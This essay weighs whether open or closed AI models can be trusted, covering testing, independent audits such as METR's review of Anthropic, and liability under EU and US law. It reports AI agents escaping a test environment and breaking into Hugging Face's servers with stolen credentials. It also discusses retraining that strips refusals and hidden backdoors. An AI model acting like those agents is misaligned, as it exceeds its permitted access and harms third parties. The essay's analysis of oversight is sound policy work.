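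Perplexity removed a fault, tested the result properly and then gave its customers a compressed copy that the test didn't cover. This could happen without anyone being dishonest, and a benefits office could easily make the same mistake by testing a full-size model on a rented server and then installing a smaller copy on its own machines.

Each modification of a model requires new checks. The Hugging Face page for R1 1776 lists 25 further models made from it, 12 of them compressed copies. Perplexity's tests covered none of these, although the results could help a tester decide what to look for.

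### Removing safeguards

Anyone who can train a model to stop refusing questions about Tiananmen Square can probably also train it to stop refusing requests for malware, because the techniques are much the same. The developer can't recall the weights once they are released. An open model's refusals therefore offer little protection against a determined criminal, even where they work. For Kimi K3, CAISI and its British counterpart found that the safeguards hadn't stopped offensive cyber tasks in the first place.

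According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot tried another approach with the model of that name. The company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the later stage, where the model learns by trial and error. Before releasing the weights, it removed security-related material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The idea is that an ability the model never acquired should be harder to restore than one hidden behind a refusal.

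Moonshot measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports these scores:

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
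| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. The released model could still exploit four out of five flaws. Attacking programs seems to rely mostly on general programming skill, so a developer probably can't weaken the model's attacks much further without making it worse at its ordinary work.

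Moonshot said it wanted to keep an open release from extending the limit of what any model could do in cyberattacks, a more modest aim than making the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Publishing scores with and without the cuts was unusually candid, and other developers should do the same. However, outsiders can't repeat the comparison, because the test is internal and Moonshot hasn't released the version without the cuts.

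Outside evaluators can test the released model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British institute AISI, reports that the model roughly matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, and that no open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. The result supports Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the best closed models. It also means people anywhere can now download a model with abilities that only the strongest closed models had in the summer.

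Someone could also try to restore the missing material by training the model on public reports of software flaws. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much training that would take, so it is hard to say how durable Moonshot's protection is.

### Trustworthy to whom

K3.1 Pro's missing security data, like other models' hacking scores, matters mainly to people who will never use the model, such as the patients of a hospital that a criminal attacks with it. A model is trustworthy to its user if she has good grounds to rely on her copy for her task. It is trustworthy to third parties if people affected by its use have good grounds to expect that it won't harm them, including when its user wants it to.

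Openness affects these two kinds of trustworthiness very differently. The benefits office needs evidence about one copy, and open weights let it test that copy, repair it and prevent any other changes. The hospital would need evidence about every copy that anyone might make, including those altered to attack hospitals. A matching hash doesn't help the hospital, because an attacker has no reason to run the version that passed the tests.

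Closed models have roughly the opposite pattern. The developer can change the service overnight, which is a nuisance to the office but also lets the developer strengthen safeguards for every user at once and cut off someone planning an attack. Third parties aren't always better off with closed models, because criminals do get past such safeguards and open models can help the hospital's own security staff. But evidence that users can trust open models isn't enough to show that anyone else can.

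The conflict can also arise inside the benefits office, because the office is the model's user and the claimant is a third party. A manager who wants to cut spending could have the model retrained to put reasons for refusing a claim at the top of each summary and supporting evidence at the end. The model might do this very reliably. The office could confirm the file's hash every morning, and no provider could interfere. The model would be entirely trustworthy to the manager, but a claimant would have good reason to distrust it. She can't examine the office's copy and may not know that anyone has changed it.

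## Using independent audits

The claimant can't examine the office's copy of a model, but she could rely on a report by someone who has. Auditors can examine much more than a developer releases to everyone when it publishes a model, perhaps including training data, internal records and the results of failed tests. But only a few qualified people see this material, so anyone who relies on their report has to judge the auditors as well as the developer.

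### The two jobs of an audit

O'Neill treats audit as one of many systems of accountability, along with professional codes, performance targets and registers of interests. She thinks these systems have two purposes. The first is to give people a reason to act in a trustworthy way, by identifying and penalising those who don't. Managers know that unwelcome consequences will follow if auditors qualify the accounts, that is, state publicly that they can't fully vouch for them. The second is to give non-experts some evidence they can use. Most parents can't assess a school for themselves, but they can read an inspector's report.

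In O'Neill's view, some systems fail at the first job, some at the second and some at both. Targets can damage the work they are supposed to measure. For example, schools that must raise exam results can distort the education they give, and medical staff can end up "watching the boxes and not the patient". Consent forms often fail at the second job. They protect a doctor from liability, but many patients can't understand them, so signing one doesn't help a patient judge whether the doctor deserves her trust.

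O'Neill observed in 2009 that Britain had spent 20 or 30 years strengthening accountability while polls generally showed falling trust. This counts against the assumption that more auditing will automatically produce more trust. It doesn't prove that accountability caused the fall, and O'Neill accepts that some of the distrust was a response to real malpractice.

The benefits office needs an audit that both makes a provider more careful with claimants' files and helps a manager with no technical training decide whether to send them. A long technical report might make the provider more careful without helping the manager decide. A badge on the provider's website would be easy to understand, but the manager might not know what the provider did to earn it.

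### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in detail how to audit the companies that build the most capable models. Third parties would use non-public information to verify the companies' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that publishing more information can't replace these audits, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

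Audits differ in how much the auditors take the company's word for. The proposal therefore grades them by "AI Assurance Level", or AAL:

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can assess | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, during a limited period | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
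| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks designed to withstand deception | All of this, and whether the company has deceived them about anything important | No |

An auditor working near the bottom of this scale might have accepted a forged medical certificate from Zholia Alemi. In a more demanding audit, the auditor would have checked with the medical school. The two highest levels aren't yet possible, so even a good audit today can't rule out that the company has seriously misled its auditors. Readers could at least use the levels to see how much the auditors had to assume.

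Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, the company could let some auditors read the most sensitive documents only on its premises. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The auditors would then have the same worry as the benefits office, because they couldn't easily tell what the summary left out.

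The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It applies to the whole organisation because tests of a single model can miss much of the risk. A model might pass every test while the company that runs it has poor security or ignores its safety staff. Harm can also occur before any customer uses a model. OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen login details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). To judge the risk of that happening again, an auditor would have to examine how OpenAI runs its tests.

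Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when they change. For the benefits office, a useful finding about a closed service might be that the provider deleted customers' files within 30 days, as of a given date and under a given contract. The manager could understand that and would know when to ask again.

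Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from a large auditing industry. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's costs, but it doesn't weaken the argument that someone independent needs to review confidential evidence.

### What an audit adds to open weights

Outsiders can already run many tests on an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they usually can't see how the developer trained the model or why the developer decided to release it.

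An auditor with access to the training records could check whether the developer had used an undisclosed dataset, or whether the training data included the questions from a well-known test. She would also be better placed to find hidden behaviour, since the teams that succeeded in the 2025 auditing game had the training data as well as the weights. At Moonshot AI, she could repeat the comparison between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the unreleased version trained without the cuts to security material.

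She could also ask which test results the developer had left out of its announcement, who could alter the training data and whether any staff had objected to the release. A partial precedent is METR's review of the methods OpenAI used to assess severe risks from its open-weight model gpt-oss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published details of the review in October 2025, including its recommendations and how OpenAI had followed them up.

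An audit's findings about a model's weights last longer when the weights are open. They will still apply next year if the office's file has the same hash as the one the auditor examined. But an audit of the developer doesn't cover the hosting company, a stranger who retrained the model or the office's own server. Security before release also matters more for an open model, because the developer can't recall the weights if someone tampered with them before release.

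Such an audit may be hard to arrange. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from cautious customers, so it has less reason to pay for one. A group of cities could pay instead, but they couldn't force the developer to open its records. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which may be reluctant to admit American auditors. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditing needs incentives for every leading developer, including those abroad.

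### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest recent investigation was of Anthropic, a company with closed models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If a company's models help it build better ones, its progress could outpace the work of making them safe.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's work at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. METR says the evaluators also saw forecasts for a future model (quoted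 in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

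The main published evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures understated its progress, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

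METR also checked what Anthropic had said about the subject in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that month's risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

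Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it wasn't false. But readers were unlikely to learn from it that the figure was so close to two, and only someone with the private version could have pointed this out. This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

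### What a reader of a redacted report relies on

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR still had the right to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

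A reader who accepts METR's conclusion is relying on METR to be honest. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks outsiders generally can't avoid this. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, before the assessment came out. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views without trusting the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other people evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

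The redacted assessment falls well short of that aim. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Another team might have drawn a different conclusion from the same material, and the public couldn't tell which team was right. Readers also have to trust that Anthropic gave METR complete and accurate data.

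If very fast progress is dangerous, it would be irresponsible to tell every competitor how to achieve it. But the same information is also commercially valuable, so a company would want to keep it secret even if publishing it were safe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for giving evaluators access to information that the company won't publish. Someone who sees only the redacted report can't tell which of these reasons explains a particular redaction.

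The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, which shows readers where many of the gaps are. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress. Readers should therefore be more cautious about the conclusion that there are no clear bottlenecks than about the benchmark figures.

But outsiders can't fully check the benchmark figures either, since some of them come from unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed apart from one sudden jump. The private data made that argument much harder to defend. This is good evidence that access can change a conclusion, but nobody else can repeat the whole calculation. By contrast, when Japan's AI Safety Institute got an implausibly low score for GLM-5.3, it could rerun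 the test and compare its result with those of two other organisations.

One remedy is to let somebody besides the auditor see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that boards, executives and in some cases regulators could receive the full report while the public gets a summary or redacted version. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. O'Neill warns against "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters", and a summary written by the company could easily become PR. The risk is smaller if the auditor writes the public version and marks what has been left out.

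The auditor can also assess the redactions. METR (2026) did this in a March review of another Anthropic report, after reading the unredacted original. This gives readers an outside opinion on whether the company removed too much, though they still have to trust the auditor.

### Whether auditors are independent enough

O'Neill jokes that a manager's idea of a good auditor is one who "comes promptly, signs anything, and goes away". A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for someone like that. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

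METR has largely avoided the payment problem. It took no fee from Anthropic, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR can't do this kind of work unless companies give it access, and it may worry that a harsh report would end that access.

Gyges (2026) presses this objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators who work inside AI companies with the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff for the job. The November assessment took roughly 1,100 hours, about as long as the benefits office would need to check 3,000 summaries. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works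 in a shared building that hosts some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR can't act as a regulator, since it can't fine Anthropic or stop it from training a model. But an evaluator can provide useful evidence without those powers, and METR published a finding that Anthropic's August report had not made clear. In O'Neill's terms, METR did part of the second job, while the first depends on whether customers, investors or governments act on that finding.

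The terms on which METR reviews Anthropic have improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can still require some redactions.

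These are real concessions, but Anthropic made them voluntarily and could withdraw them. A law that required audits would help more than another promise, because a company that disliked its auditor could replace it but couldn't do without one. Such a law wouldn't solve the problem of social ties. Few people understand these systems well, and many of them know one another, so a very strict rule against such ties could exclude some of the best-qualified auditors.

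An auditor can be financially independent and still only tick boxes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope of their work as problems emerge, instead of confirming that the company has followed its own checklist. An earlier METR review shows the difference. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) examined the answers instead of just confirming that the survey existed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also thought the sample was too small to show much. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since, but said that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it.

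Cotra has a more basic worry about audits of the most serious risks, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Auditors of company accounts, by contrast, can apply detailed accounting rules. AI companies' claims about this risk are also often too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra would therefore like outsiders to spend more of their effort producing new evidence, as scientists do. This seems right for that kind of risk, where a certificate of compliance could give false comfort. The lack of settled methods is less of an obstacle for the benefits office, because an auditor can already check whether a provider deletes files when it says it does.

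### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also need a company's staff to explain what its records mean. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

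OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the investigation itself, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter says he consulted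 his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for dismissing her, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has good reason to control what its staff tell outsiders, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation, especially if the rule is new. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified, because someone who doesn't know which rule the three allegedly broke may decide it is safer to say as little as possible.

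Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or restricting evaluators' access. The relationship evidently survived at first, since on 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. But the testing may have taken place before the dismissals, so it doesn't show what access METR will get in future.

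The researchers' careers also show why Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period between jobs. Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, Balesni was a founding member of the evaluation company Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. People with that experience are useful because they know what evaluators need, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason not to offend it.

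The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do that without conceding anything about the dismissals, and clear rules would be easier for it to enforce. Evaluators could also insist on interviewing staff without a manager present, and on telling readers if the company refuses. METR can mark where a company has removed a passage from its report, but this doesn't reveal what an engineer was too worried to mention.

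## Establishing who answers for failures

Suppose the benefits office has tested its model carefully, but the model's summary of a claimant's file still leaves out a June letter from her doctor explaining that she can't work. The caseworker sees no recent medical evidence and refuses the claim, and the claimant loses 600 euros a month until she wins an appeal six months later.

Access to the model doesn't help her much. If the weights are public, an expert could study why the letter disappeared, but nobody has a duty to hire one. Verification doesn't get her money back either. A test may have accurately shown that the model omits evidence from one file in 1,000, and hers was one of those files. She needs accountability, which means an identifiable party has a duty to explain the failure, put it right and bear the consequences. An audit can support this, but an auditor usually can't order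 anyone to pay her.

### Accountability as a reason for confidence

Accountability can also give people some confidence before anything goes wrong. A claimant can't examine the model, but if the office would lose a lot by wrongly refusing claims, she has reason to expect that the office examined it. The strength of that reason depends on what the office would actually lose.

Suppose again that one summary in 200 omits something important and that the office handles 10,000 files a year. If each of the 50 affected claimants loses 3,600 euros, as she did, the total loss is 180,000 euros. A second reader who caught nearly all these mistakes for 60,000 euros a year would be well worth the money. But if the office only has to repay what it wrongly withheld, it has no financial reason to hire one, because it owed the money anyway. If just five of the 50 appeal, the office keeps the 162,000 euros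 it owes the other 45.

Compensation on top of the arrears would help, but so few claimants appeal that each successful one would have to receive about ten times her loss before the payments matched the harm. It would be cheaper to help more claimants notice the mistakes. If every refusal listed the medical evidence the caseworker had considered, the claimant could see at once that her June letter was missing.

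### Bryson's objection to trusting AI

In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues that talk of trusting AI hides the people who should answer for it. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. Software is not a peer, so by her definition people cannot trust it. She also argues that they should not need to, because engineers can build AI so that people know how likely it is to do its task, and the law can hold the people behind it accountable when it causes damage.

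Bryson argues that companies can be held accountable for their AI systems even if the systems are complex, or learn and act on their own. Her reason is that the people who work in banks and governments also learn and act on their own, and their brains are harder to inspect than any program, yet societies have held these institutions accountable for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. She wants software developers to keep similar records of their code, data and tests, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove that they took proper care. She opposes making AI systems legally responsible, and calls an AI system with legal personhood "the ultimate shell company", because the law deters people through their fear of losing money, status or liberty, and an AI system has no such fear.

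Technology and Society's *AI vs “AI”* parodies the familiar excuses she has in mind. In the parody, when a self-driving car crashes, its makers blame the driver for not paying attention, or say that the system has learned things and is no longer under their control.

Bryson is right that a system's complexity doesn't excuse the people who chose to sell or use it, but her example of driverless cars is less convincing for the benefits office. She wrote in 2018 that after every death involving one, the public knew within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did. The office's log can show that the doctor's letter went into the model and didn't appear in the summary, but not why the model left it out. Also, one company usually answers for a car, whereas an open model may have passed through a developer, a stranger who retrained it and a hosting company before it reached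 the office, and each can blame the others.

The main reply to Bryson is that users need a word for what they ask of the system itself. A caseworker deciding whether to skim a summary wants to know whether it is likely to be complete, and she can't learn that from knowing who is liable for omissions. A provider could compensate every victim promptly and still sell a bad summariser. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, comes close to this reply. He agrees with Bryson that the moral sense of trust doesn't suit AI, but thinks "trustworthiness" is too well established to drop. He would keep it for people's reliance on a system's knowledge or expertise, and apply it to both the model and the people, data and processes around it.

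Isaac also acknowledges that developers may use the word in this sense while users hear something closer to trust in a person, which is much of what worries Bryson. The danger seems greatest when the word is used instead of naming the person responsible, as when a claimant asks who refused her claim and is told that the model let her down.

### One refused claim under three arrangements

The office answers to the claimant first, whichever model it chose. It made the decision, she has no contract with anyone else, and it can reopen her claim before anyone knows why the model failed. The choice of model affects whom the office can turn to afterwards.

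If the office ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it probably has no one to turn to. Apertus 1.5, for example, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the work "AS IS" and "WITHOUT WARRANTIES OR CONDITIONS OF ANY KIND" unless the law or a written agreement requires otherwise. Another clause excludes most claims for damages. The developer may fix the fault in its next release, but it hasn't promised the office anything.

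However, the office does have good evidence. It holds the exact model files that produced the summary, so an expert can run the claimant's file again through both the original weights and the office's compressed copy, say 50 times each. If the original includes the letter every time and the compressed copy omits it 20 times, the compression is very likely at fault, and the technicians who installed that copy can replace it. If the office used the stranger's derivative, the same experiment could show that his retraining caused the omission, but the office still wouldn't know his name or address.

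If the office uses a hosting company, it has a contract with that company. The host should answer for running the promised model with the promised settings, but will probably blame the weights for any other failure. The office can test that claim by running the published weights itself. It could also ask the host to accept responsibility for omissions whatever their cause. The Apache licence allows anyone who redistributes the software to charge for a warranty, provided they offer it only on their own behalf. If a host refused to offer one at any reasonable price, that would be some evidence that it was unwilling to rely on the model itself.

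A closed provider trained the model and runs it, so it can't blame another supplier. It can also fix the fault for every customer at once. The provider can still blame the office for giving poor instructions or not reading the file. The office may struggle to prove its case if the provider has since replaced the version that produced the summary.

The contract may not provide much compensation either. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023 limited its total liability, with some exceptions, to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If the office paid 20,000 euros a year under similar terms, the limit would cover one claimant's loss but only a ninth of the losses of 50 claimants. This is still better than an open licence that offers no compensation, and a large city might negotiate a higher limit.

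### The EU's AI Act

The law can impose duties that no contract mentions. Suppose the office is in the European Union. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems put on the market or into service, prohibited uses, or systems such as chatbots that must tell people they are dealing with AI.

The Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits as high-risk, so releasing one under an open licence doesn't exempt it. It is harder to say whether a summariser is high-risk, because the Act leaves out some systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, as long as they don't profile people. A provider could argue that summarising is preparatory, but the claimant could answer that the caseworker read only the summary.

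General-purpose models, such as the one that a summariser is built on, have a separate exemption. Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, as long as they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, which are generally the most capable ones.

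Someone can take on the duties of a provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one in a way that leaves it high-risk, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The office could therefore become a provider by turning a general model into a tool for scoring claims. The test for becoming the provider of a modified model is different. European Commission guidance from July 2025 suggests that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Retraining a large model on the office's payslips would fall far short of that.

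Most of this won't help a claimant in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the rules for systems on the high-risk list now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amendments treat the people using a system, as well as its developer, as possible sources of bias, and let users process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct it. The office might therefore be able to check whether its model omits evidence more often for disabled claimants.

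The Act mainly sets rules and penalties and doesn't give an injured person a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) is intended to compensate people harmed by defective products. It replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers software, including AI systems and software supplied as an online service.

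The directive is unlikely to help the claimant, whichever model the office used. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not the loss of a benefit. She could perhaps claim if the refusal had made her ill, but otherwise she has to rely on benefits law and other national rules.

The directive's treatment of open source matters more in a hospital. Suppose a hospital uses the same model to summarise medical records, and one summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy. A doctor prescribes penicillin and the patient nearly dies. Whether she can claim against the supplier depends largely on how it supplied the model.

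| Supplier | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| A volunteer who publishes an open-source model with no commercial purpose | Exempt |
| A company that gives away weights as part of its business | Covered, even though the download is free |
| A company that builds a volunteer's open model into software it sells | Covered, including for faults in the model |
| A company that substantially alters a model and supplies the result | Covered as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the fault lies in a part it didn't affect |
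| A closed provider | Covered, including for faults in its own updates |

The exemption covers free and open-source software only if its development or supply is non-commercial. Moonshot AI would struggle to meet that condition, because it sells access to the Kimi models whose weights it gives away. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial. But if the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November 2026 put the model on the European market, that was too early for the new rules to apply to it.

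A developer might also argue that a bare file of weights isn't a product, because the directive's recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, treat "the mere source code of software" as information and not as a product. The comparison seems weak, since people can't read weights as they read source code, and they usually download them to run the model. Courts will have to decide the question.

To defend itself, a company that altered the model would have to prove that its changes didn't affect the part of the product that failed. This would be difficult because retraining can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Open weights would help, because an expert could compare the original model with the altered version. A hobbyist who posted a derivative probably falls outside the directive, since they weren't acting commercially.

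Under the directive, a contract can't limit a supplier's liability to the injured person, so "AS IS" in a licence wouldn't defeat the patient's claim against a company that the directive covers. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A patient can therefore get evidence about a closed model that its developer would never publish.

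But a company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. If the omission came from a well-hidden backdoor, that defence could succeed, since researchers can't yet reliably detect such backdoors.

### Proposals in the United States

Three members of the US Congress have proposed a liability rule in a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the rule would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

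The rule seems to suit a model that breaks into another company's computers better than one that omits a letter from a summary. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The case for liability is strong when the developer was running the model. It is less clear what should happen if a stranger runs a downloaded copy, which the developer cannot monitor or switch off.

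The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of AI, has drafted a model product liability bill that treats a frontier developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Developers of open models know that people will retrain published weights to remove their safeguards, so an injured person could argue that the change was foreseeable and the developer remained liable. The institute's separate strict liability bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's liability (summarised in Future of Life Institute, 2026). A large provider could not then use its terms of service to make a small city pay for the model's failures.

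### Whether to exempt open developers

One argument for an exemption is that a developer who has published a model's weights can't correct a stranger's copy or stop a hospital from using the model for work it does badly. Another is that many open developers have little revenue. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* records that the directive's drafters exempted non-commercial open-source software to avoid hampering innovation or research. Open-source developers raised a similar concern about a draft EU cyber security law. In Computing's *EU Cyber Resilience Act is a threat to open source in Europe*, Joe Brockmeier of the database company Percona warned that the draft might treat a project as commercial if any contributor was paid, which would hurt smaller players.

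Supporters of strict liability say it need not hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about a Californian bill, argues that strict liability only makes developers pay for the damage their systems do. If a model does more good than harm, its developer should be able to afford these payments.

Making developers pay for the harm their models cause works much better for closed models than for open ones. Suppose a model brings society benefits worth 100 million euros and causes 10 million euros of harm. A closed developer that collects 30 million in fees can pay for the harm and still make money. An open developer might gain only 3 million through its reputation and a little consulting. If it had to pay the 10 million, it wouldn't release the model, and society would lose 90 million in net benefits. Anyone who gives away something useful faces the same problem.

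The injured patient has an equally good argument. She didn't choose the model or benefit from the developer giving it away, and her injury is the same whether or not the hospital paid for the software. An exemption that leaves her with nobody to claim from makes her bear the loss so that others can have a free model.

The best compromise is to make the organisations that use or sell a free model answer for most of its failures, because they benefit from it, choose what it does, and can test it and buy insurance. The directive partly does this by making a company liable for a defective open component in its product. The July amendments to the AI Act take a similar approach to AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The action expected of a provider against misuse depends partly on its control over the system and on whether it released the system openly.

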